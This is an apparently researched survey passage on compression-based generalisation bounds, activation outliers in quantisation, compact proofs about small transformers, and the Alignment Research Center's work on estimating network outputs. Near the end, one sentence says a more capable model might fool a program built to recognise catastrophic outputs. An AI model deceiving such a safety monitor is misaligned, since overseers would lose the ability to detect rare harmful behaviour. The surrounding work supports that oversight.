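Wider networks had a higher compression ratio, but their compressed files still grew slowly with width. This made their bounds worse, even though wide networks usually generalise better. Lotfi and colleagues suspected that their compression method was the cause. The bounds also cover only networks trained inside the subspace, so an ordinary network with the same architecture might have learned something less compressible.

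### Bounds for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) applied a similar method to language models and obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for them. It counted each document as one training example, because the words within a document depend on each other. This left so few examples that the models had to be extremely compressed for the bounds to be non-vacuous, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

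Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead. Their proof uses a theorem about sequences in which each item may depend on the earlier ones. A dataset has far more tokens than documents, so the files could be much larger. It was enough to take published models and quantise them, which means storing each weight in only a few bits:

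| Model | Number of weights | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA 2 | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA 2 | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA 2 | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Within each family, the guarantee gets worse as the model grows, although the larger LLaMA models fit the text better. At two bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes 140 billion bits, or 0.117 bits for each of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the dataset. The smallest LLaMA model takes a tenth of that. The guarantee's penalty for model size grows with the square root of the number of bits per token, so it is roughly three times as large for the biggest model as for the smallest.

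These bounds also guarantee less than the ones for images. They limit the average loss on new next tokens drawn for contexts from the training text, but not the loss on new contexts. Still, word-frequency tables can't explain the results. The bound for a table based on the previous two tokens was 15.3 bits, compared with 9.0 for a GPT-2 model given only two tokens. With four tokens, the table's bound rose to 22.4 because it has to store many more combinations, while GPT-2's fell to 7.9.

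Lotfi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and some random. As they stored the weights at lower precision, accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on those generated by formulas. Compression therefore removes some kinds of knowledge before others, and average loss can rise only slightly even when many memorised facts are gone.

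### Larger models and the information they store

Developers usually train larger models on more text. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing power. They proved a bound whose main penalty is

C ln V, where C ≈ (weights / tokens) × (bits per weight) × ln 2

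and V is the number of possible tokens. The older penalty grew with √C, which is much larger when C is small. Smaller terms account for variation in the loss between tokens, very confident wrong predictions and the damage from quantisation. For three-bit weights and 50,000 possible tokens, they estimate that all the terms add up to about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, and random guessing gives about 11.

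For Pythia models quantised to four bits, the bound and the measured loss both improved with size. The variation in loss and the damage from quantisation shrank, but the main penalty stayed the same because the ratio of weights to tokens and the number of bits per weight were both fixed. Finzi and colleagues then used the training run itself to test whether larger models store less information per weight.

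In their method, prequential coding, a hypothetical sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the model's predictions, and better predictions require fewer bits. The receiver decodes the batch, both train on it, and they repeat this with the next batch. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. Subtracting the bits the final model would need to encode the text from the total bits sent gives an estimate of the information in the model. If five batches take 10, 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits, and the final model could encode each in 3 bits, the estimate is 26 − 15 = 11 bits.

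For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with four times as many weights, trained on four times as much text, would hold about twice as much information. The estimate was larger than the four-bit file at the sizes tested, but if the trends continue, it would fall below the file size at around 20 to 30 billion weights. The subtraction doesn't produce a file that can be used to rebuild the model, so it is weaker evidence than a working code.

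### A code that doesn't grow with the number of weights

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that does produce such a file. A "student" model generates a numbered list of sample texts from a shared random seed. A "teacher" model, trained on real data, then determines which sample the student trains on, under a rule that makes the chosen samples follow the teacher's distribution. The file records only the numbers of the chosen samples. Anyone with the seed, the untrained student and the file can repeat the training exactly, without the teacher.

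The cost depends on how much the two models disagree. Suppose the student gives heads a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 60%. Recording one particular toss takes a full bit. Conveying a random toss that follows the teacher's probabilities takes only

0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.03 bits

on average, apart from an overhead that becomes negligible in large batches. If the models agree completely, the student can train on its own first sample at almost no cost.

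In tests on text and images with models of 100 million weights, this method used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than prequential coding. Language models trained with 20 tokens per weight needed about one bit per weight, and this number fell as the models grew. At equal loss, larger models needed fewer bits in total, even as the number of weights increased 100-fold. Averaging the predictions of up to eight models also reduced the bits needed to reach a given loss. These results support Lotfi and colleagues' suspicion that their own method had made wide networks look too complex. However, a larger student also uses more computing power to decode the file, and Qiu and colleagues think this explains part of the advantage.

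These bounds were better than those from four-bit quantisation, even assuming that quantisation does no damage. They also predicted the effect of repeating data. When training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass, because the file then grew faster than the training loss fell.

The guarantee applies to the student, which only approximates a normally trained model. The code also never gets shorter, even if the student later forgets something it learned. In practice, the method is useful for measuring size rather than saving storage, because producing the file can take too long to be feasible.

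In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the older prequential estimate on 540 image networks that differed in depth, batch size, weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and random seed. On CIFAR-10, its correlation with the gap between training and test loss was 0.92, compared with 0.25 for another estimate of the information in the weights. But the prequential estimate adds up a network's losses on images it hasn't yet trained on and subtracts the network's final training loss, so it already contains something close to the gap it is meant to predict. The high correlation is therefore weaker evidence of a link between description length and the gap than it first appears.

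### The local learning coefficient

A network can also be compressible because many nearby weight settings work almost equally well, so its weights need little precision. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is at most ε higher. For small ε, leaving out a logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

where c is a constant. With two weights, a and b, both zero at the solution, the coefficient depends on how the loss rises around it:

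| Rise in loss | Settings within ε | λ | Effect of making ε 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | A disc of area πε | 1 | 100 times less room |
| a² (b has no effect) | A strip of width 2√ε | 1/2 | 10 times less room |
| a⁴ (b has no effect) | A strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | About 3 times less room |

Picking out a region of this size takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, plus a constant. For ε = 1/1,024, that is 10 bits when λ = 1, 5 when λ = 1/2 and 2.5 when λ = 1/4. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d weights has λ = d/2. Neural networks have lower values because some weights can be changed without changing the function. This freedom, called degeneracy, also makes simple functions common among random networks.

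Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large transformer, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights near their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises on average. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) compared such estimates with the compressibility of Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights, saved at different points in training. To measure compressibility, they rounded the weights to a limited number of values and found the fewest values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5.

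Over much of training, this number rose almost in a straight line with λ (R² of about 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). The theory predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values, so the high R² overstates the match with theory. The researchers also left some saved versions out of the fit. Both quantities generally rise during training, and plotting compressibility against the training step gives similar curves. The results show that models become harder to compress as they train, but not that λ predicts compressibility better than training time.

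Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with low-rank ones, models with a higher λ were mostly harder to compress, but the trend levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding random noise to the weights gave the expected pattern when the noise was proportional to each weight, but not when its size was fixed. Removing attention heads gave results too irregular to compare. Urdshals and colleagues warn that their estimates of λ depend on the sampling settings and may differ from the true coefficient.

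### How a few huge activations obstruct quantisation

Developers quantise models mainly to save memory and computing time, so they often want to store activations as well as weights in few bits. A simple four-bit scheme has 15 evenly spaced levels. If all activations lie between −1 and 1, the levels are 0.14 apart. A single activation of 100 increases the spacing to 14.3, and every ordinary activation rounds to zero. Even with eight bits, the ordinary activations would share only three levels. *S2D* (2026) describes how one extreme value can push almost all the others into the same bin.

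Such outliers are common in transformers. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to work around them. LLM.int8() stores the few affected channels at higher precision. SmoothQuant shrinks the activations in a channel and enlarges the matching weights by the same factor. For example, an activation of 100 and a weight of 0.02 become 10 and 0.2, so their product is still 2.

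One cause is softmax, the function that makes an attention head's proportions add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to add must still attend to something. Many heads learn to attend to a token that carries little information, often the first, which researchers call an attention sink. For a head to put 99.9% of its attention on one token out of 1,000, that token's match score must be about 13.8 higher than the others. Very large activations in the sink token can produce this difference. Attention patterns can therefore mislead when read as explanations, because strong attention to a sink may mean that the head is doing almost nothing.

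Networks that use normalisation can also use an outlier to shrink the other entries in a vector. Suppose a vector has 100 entries, all equal to 1, and normalisation divides it by the square root of the average squared entry. The entries stay at 1. If one entry grows to 100, the divisor becomes about 10, and the other 99 entries shrink to about 0.1. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that transformers need this rescaling during training and would lose it if outliers were simply suppressed.

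### Changing the optimiser

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that adaptive optimisers such as Adam are a main source of outliers. Adam's separate step size for each weight gives individual channels a special role, and Muon avoids this by updating each weight matrix as a whole. According to the survey, switching to Muon is not enough to eliminate outliers, but Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which combines Muon with two other changes, did eliminate them.

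*S2D* found that Adam with weight decay and Muon both produced large outliers, which came from unusually large singular values in the preceding weight matrix. Adding a penalty on those singular values greatly reduced the outliers and improved performance at four-bit precision. The penalty can be applied after a model's main training.

*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with each optimiser. Their weights had similar distributions, so weight distribution could not explain why the Muon models tolerated quantisation better. On four benchmarks, the Muon models had lower activation kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the rarest values are. On a fifth, their kurtosis was slightly higher, yet they still tolerated four-bit storage better. Outliers are therefore probably only part of the reason the optimiser matters.

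### Adding gates and changing softmax

A gate multiplies a signal by a learned factor, usually between zero and one. If an attention head has a gate on its output, it can switch itself off without a sink. Gates can also rescale activations directly, so that the network no longer needs an outlier for this. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* compared three designs by the benchmark points they lost when weights and activations were both stored in four bits:

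| Design | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Gate added to normalisation | 1.23 |
| Gated attention | 1.50 |
| Learned scaling before normalisation | 2.76 |

Learned scaling mostly moves the outliers elsewhere, and the network still relies on them. With gated normalisation, activations stayed small throughout training.

Another approach is to change softmax itself. A variant called Softmax₁ adds 1 to the denominator:

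e^(s_i) / (1 + Σ_j e^(s_j))

If a head sees two tokens and both have a match score of −5, ordinary softmax gives each of them 50% of the attention. Softmax₁ gives each about 0.7%, so the head adds almost nothing. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) tested this idea in transformers that use softmax both for attention and to choose which earlier layers to read from. It replaced both softmaxes and linked them so that layers with little to add received less weight. Across three models, average kurtosis fell by 95.9% and the largest activation by 81.75%. With four-bit weights and activations, scores on a school mathematics test rose by 42% on average. The baseline had the same unusual design, which is especially prone to outliers, so ordinary transformers might gain less.

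These experiments show that engineers can make a network much easier to store by changing its architecture or training settings. The gains come from smoother activations, though, which don't necessarily result from a simpler function.

### Small files that nobody can read

The 1.2 KB file for CIFAR-10 would fit on a printed page, but it reveals almost nothing about how the network works. Each of its 3,500 numbers changes weights throughout the network in a random pattern, so no number corresponds to an edge, a wheel or any other feature. The requential file is a list of choices between computer-generated texts. Decoding it requires repeating the whole training run, which produces an ordinary network with as many weights as the original.

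Compression can make individual weights harder to interpret. QuIP, the method behind the quantised LLaMA models, multiplies weight matrices by random rotations before rounding them. A rotation can turn the list (100, 0, 0, 0) into (50, 50, 50, 50), which is easier to round because no entry is much larger than the others. But if the first entry had a clear meaning, that meaning is now spread over all four. In OpenAI's sparse models, by contrast, widening a model lengthened its full description but made its circuits smaller and so easier to interpret. Some researchers therefore measure understanding by how much an explanation shortens a proof about the network's behaviour, rather than by the network's file size.

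## Tests of explanations by proof length and prediction accuracy

Researchers can measure a small network's accuracy by running it on every possible input. A correct explanation of how the network works should lead to nearly the same answer with less computation. Researchers have used this idea to build two tests that don't depend on whether the explanation sounds convincing. A compact proof uses the explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy without checking every input. A mechanistic estimate predicts the network's average output from its weights, without a guarantee, but the prediction may be closer to the true value.

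### Proving that a network finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP block. On average, they answer 99.92% of inputs correctly.

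They all work in much the same way. The match score rises by about 1.236 for each step up in value, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. In the list 10, 50, 3, 49, the 50 gets about 77% of the attention and the 49 gets nearly all the rest. The head copies the numbers in those proportions, so 50 gets the highest output score.

Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by counting arithmetic operations.

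They wrote 102 proof strategies. The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. A much shorter one, the cubic proof, relies on attention taking a weighted average. If the network is right on [20, 50, 20, 31], [7, 50, 7, 31] and a few similar lists, it must also be right on [20, 50, 7, 31]. The calculation therefore needs to cover only lists with at most three different numbers.

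The other 100 strategies, called sub-cubic, avoid going through every combination of three numbers. To do so, they need more of the explanation, such as the fact that a number's match score hardly depends on the final token. This makes the table of match scores close to a matrix of rank 1, with a largest singular value about 600 times the next. The table shows averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
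|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank match scores | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of match scores | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% | 2¹² |

A proof that skips part of the network must use the worst case for that part. Suppose a proof needs a lower limit on the sum of y and z − y, where y is 0 or 10 and z lies between −1 and 1. Taken separately, the terms have minimums of 0 and −11, which gives a limit of −11. But y cancels in the sum, which is therefore never below −1. Gross and colleagues recovered much of this kind of loss by moving the average of one term into the other before taking the minimum. This raised the guarantee of the basic sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%. It works only if someone knows which parts of the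 network barely vary with which inputs.

Unexplained dimensionality is the number of values someone would still have to fill in by observation, assuming the explanation has the right structure. With no explanation, that is 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million lists, or about a billion values. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values unexplained, which the researchers take as a sign that compact proofs require understanding. Proof length and unexplained dimensionality are closely related, though, because a calculation that goes through fewer values usually takes fewer steps.

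Comparing networks gives better evidence because the proof strategy stays fixed. Strategies that treat the match scores as a rank-1 matrix gave tighter guarantees for networks whose matrix was closer to rank 1. In the clearest case, closeness to rank 1 accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks.

### Small errors with no pattern

The table of match scores is a product of several matrices. Approximating the product by a rank-1 matrix causes little error. Approximating each factor separately would take less computation, but the error bound must cover the case where all the small errors combine in the worst possible way. This made the bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless.

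When many small errors are added together, the total is usually much smaller than the worst case. For example, a hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.1, but they could add up to 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If they are right, longer proofs may be the only way to get tight guarantees for deep networks, even when the main algorithm is simple.

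They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with arguments about the typical case. Wu (2024) had already tried this on almost the same task in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, by estimating the average probability that a network assigns to the right answer.

### Numerical integration in the Pizza network

Proofs about MLP blocks are harder to shorten than proofs about attention because MLP activation functions are nonlinear. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies the MLP block in networks that use the Pizza algorithm for modular addition. This block has to double the angle of the midpoint between two points on a circle. Earlier researchers ran the block on every input and confirmed that it does this, but their check doesn't explain how.

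Yip and colleagues found that each neuron works mainly with one circle and has its own shift φ. If the midpoint is at angle s, the neuron's activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(s + φ)). The neuron changes the score of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(kc + 2φ), where k is the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates the area under a curve:

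∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − kc), for φ from −π to π

The doubled angle 2s appears on the right, and the score is highest when kc matches it. Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve. For s = 0 and the correct answer, the exact area is 0.667. Eight evenly spaced neurons starting at φ = 0 give a total of 0.785, and 16 give 0.693.

This explanation makes a much shorter proof possible. The curve is never steeper than a slope of 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's shift, the curve's height differs from that of the neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these limits takes one pass through the 512 neurons, and the result holds for every pair of inputs. Checking all the inputs would mean running the MLP block on 3,481 pairs.

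In the network the researchers studied most closely, the true error was 3–5% of the average size of the integral, while the proof guaranteed only that it was below 48–70%. Any limit below 100% counts as informative, so the explanation passes the test, but the guaranteed limit is at least ten times the true error. Errors from having too many neurons in one place partly cancel errors from having too few in the next, and the researchers have no way to prove how much without heavy computation.

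They also trained 150 other networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, as the explanation requires. In most of those 100, the integral was a good approximation.

The formula for the Clock algorithm fitted the final scores better than the formula for Pizza, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86. Most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which a description of the main algorithm alone would have missed. This wave helps the correct answer most when the midpoint is near the centre of the circle, where Pizza works poorly.

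### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on N random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error is then the variance of the output divided by N. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that a method which uses the network's structure should always be able to estimate the average at least as accurately in the same computing time.

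In its simplest form, the principle states that every architecture has an estimator G that works for all weights θ. G also receives an explanation π, which can be at most a constant times as long as θ. In about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, G must achieve

(G(θ, π, ε) − average output)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

G must also be mechanistic, which the centre has not formally defined. Roughly, this means G has to deduce its answer from the network's structure and can't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested, and the only explanation available suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would count only the hundred known cases and answer 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits.

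π could satisfy the simple form just by containing the average. To prevent this, the centre splits the input into a context and a remainder, and requires the estimates to be good on average over random contexts, so one memorised number is no longer enough.

Structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a small probability. If a harmful output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding a single case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. The centre wants such estimates so that developers can train AI models to avoid catastrophic behaviour that is too rare to appear in tests.

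### Predicting the output of a wide random network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to MLPs with random weights. The method uses one network's weights to predict the network's average output over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, without ever running the network.

Instead, it carries a description of the activations' distribution from layer to layer. The simplest version tracks the average of each activation and a single number for their average variance. The next version tracks the average μ of each activation and the full covariance matrix Σ, which records how the activations vary together. Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes these to

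μ → Wμ, Σ → WΣWᵀ

The activation function is harder to handle. Each neuron adds up many inputs, so its total is approximately normally distributed, and formulas give the average and variance after ReLU. For a total with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, ReLU's output has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If the total's average is 0.5 and its variance is still 1, the output's average is 0.70. The method does this for every neuron and passes the results to the next layer.

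More accurate versions also track higher cumulants, which describe how a distribution differs from a normal one. The third cumulants, for example, capture skew. For a network of fixed depth and width n, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error that falls like 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that their fastest version needs about n times fewer operations than sampling to guarantee the same small error, on average over random weights. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but experiments with ReLU, GELU and tanh gave similar results.

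At a width of 256, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling when they tracked cumulants up to order 4. The researchers conjecture that the error is at most proportional to

(L/n)ᴷ

where L is the number of hidden layers. With K = 3, doubling the width would divide this limit by eight and doubling the depth would multiply it by eight, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even make the estimate worse. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the current program does relatively worse, though it still beats sampling with two hidden layers.

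The initial scale doesn't affect the relative error in these ReLU networks. They have no biases, so multiplying all the weights by a constant scales the outputs and the estimates equally. For tanh the scale should matter, because larger weights push more neurons into the flat parts of the curve. Wu and colleagues tested only one scale for tanh, chosen to keep signals stable from layer to layer, so their results don't show how accurate the method is with larger weights.

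The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. In one test, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability that a signal exceeds 3. Using about as much compute as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. That many samples would almost always include no cases above the threshold.

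Trained networks are much harder because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the method ignores these. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests describing a structured distribution from which the trained weights could have been randomly drawn. This would amount to compressing the weights, but the centre doesn't expect the idea to work in quite this form. Deep random networks are also unsolved. The centre's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites others to improve its methods for them, and allows contestants to use sampling. AIcrowd, the contest's co-organiser, calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

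A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so its weights take fewer bits to store than those of an MLP with as many layers. But the Alignment Research Center expects random recurrent networks to be much harder to estimate than random MLPs, because reusing weights makes complicated structure far more likely to arise by chance.

### Activation functions with a mean of zero

A related question is how much a random network's outputs on different inputs have in common. In October 2025, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, showed that the answer depends on one property of the activation function σ. The outputs become nearly independent exactly when σ is nonlinear and

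E[σ(z)] = 0

where z has a standard normal distribution and E denotes the average. Tanh meets this condition, while ReLU and GELU do not.

To see why, let k be the correlation between a neuron's inputs for two different network inputs. In a very wide network, the correlation in the next layer is

C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²]

where z₁ and z₂ are standard normal variables with correlation k. For unrelated signals, C(0) equals E[σ(z)]²/E[σ(z)²]. ReLU's average is 0.40, so even unrelated signals come out with a correlation of 0.32. Subtracting this average from ReLU's output removes the effect:

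| Activation function | Correlation at the start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(z) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| ReLU(z) − 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

As layers are added, the first correlation approaches 1 and the second approaches 0. Dunbar and Aaronson proved this for weights scaled to keep the signals' size constant, using an approximation that leaves out small effects of finite width. Their result fits the experiments in which random ReLU networks computed simple functions and random tanh networks computed more complex ones.

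In a network with trainable biases, the next layer's biases can cancel the constant 0.40, so ReLU and shifted ReLU networks can represent exactly the same functions. The shift therefore changes only which functions are common when the weights are random.

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted networks that behave like random functions so they could use them to restate the computational no-coincidence conjecture. The Alignment Research Center's original version concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits in which no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros. In a random circuit, each has about a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so about 2ⁿ of them should do so. For n = 10 that is 1,024 inputs, and the chance of having none is roughly 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

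The conjecture is that if a circuit nevertheless has none, a short explanation exists, though people may not be able to find it. There should be a fast program that accepts at least one short explanation for every circuit with this property, but accepts none for 99% of random circuits. This would suggest that very unlikely behaviour leaves detectable structure, but if the conjecture is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common.

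The neural version uses random tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. As stated, this property seems too common for the conjecture to work. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so a random function would have one such input on average and none about 37% of the time. The program would then have to accept explanations for far more than 1% of networks. Requiring only half of the outputs to be negative would make the property rare enough. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true, and they note that their networks' outputs are further from independent than those of random reversible circuits.

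### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The centre's researchers have spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Complete |
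| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

The researchers judge whether an explanation is complete by counting the bits of surprise it leaves. For the smallest network, they checked the signs and sizes of its weights (14 bits), made four comparisons (4 bits) and confirmed two near-equalities to one part in 2¹¹ (22 bits). The centre's standard for full understanding is that the total must be no more than the amount of selection training needed to find the weights, and 40 bits plausibly meets it. A similar case-by-case check would fail for deeper networks, because the number of cases grows exponentially.

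The researchers partly understand the 432-weight network. Two of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, with new input x, they change approximately as follows:

a → ReLU(a + b), b → ReLU(x − a − b)

Starting from zero, the inputs 3, 9 and 5 take (a, b) through (0, 3), (3, 6) and (9, 0). The sum a + b is always the largest number so far. A third neuron subtracts the latest input from this maximum. Two more neurons compute the maximum with one of the recent numbers left out, and also subtract the latest input. Leaving 9 out of this list lowers the maximum to 5, the second-largest number.

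The researchers used this idea to build a 99% accurate network by hand. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are more densely connected, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own design. When they released the collection, they said that estimating this network's accuracy just as well as sampling does would be a major breakthrough.

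A small network is therefore not necessarily easy to understand. At 32 bits per weight, the 432 weights take up only 1.7 KB. By contrast, a random MLP with four hidden layers of width 256 has 327,680 weights, yet the method for wide networks predicts its average output better than sampling does. The method works there because the weights have no structure beyond their randomness. The small network has been trained, and it is too narrow for errors to average out.

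The centre's standard is strict. Someone who knows what five of the neurons do understands part of the network, even though this doesn't yet lead to a good estimate of its accuracy.

### Explanations for people and explanations for programs

The Alignment Research Center doesn't expect people to read its explanations, because it thinks neural networks contain structures "far too complex to allow for a full human understanding". An explanation could be as long and as hard to read as the network itself, provided an algorithm can use it. The centre's researchers don't entirely agree on what to call this approach. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, while the AlgZoo post describes the centre's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

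The main argument for explanations that only programs can use is that many details may have no readable explanation. In the networks that find the largest number, people understood the algorithm but could not say briefly why its small errors cancel. A program can keep track of thousands of such details, whether or not they correspond to human ideas. Researchers can also score the result objectively by comparing its error with that of sampling.

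However, an estimator can only estimate a quantity that someone has specified. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, developers first need a program that recognises one, and the centre acknowledges that a more capable model might fool it. The method for wide random MLPs also requires a formula for the distribution of inputs, which nobody has for ordinary text. A person who reads a circuit can notice a problem that nobody had thought to specify. For example, the averaging step in OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit suggested that the model would fail on long lists.

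People can also check whether a readable explanation is true. The matching sampling principle doesn't require the estimator to verify what the explanation states. The centre considers this acceptable when an algorithm builds the explanation alongside training, because any proof that the method works would cover the explanations too. No such method exists yet for ordinary trained networks.

Compact proofs fall between these positions. A program can verify them, but in both studies described here, people had to understand the network before they could shorten the proof. This keeps people involved but limits the method to networks that someone can already explain. Gross and colleagues add that their proofs led to no fundamentally new insights into their networks.
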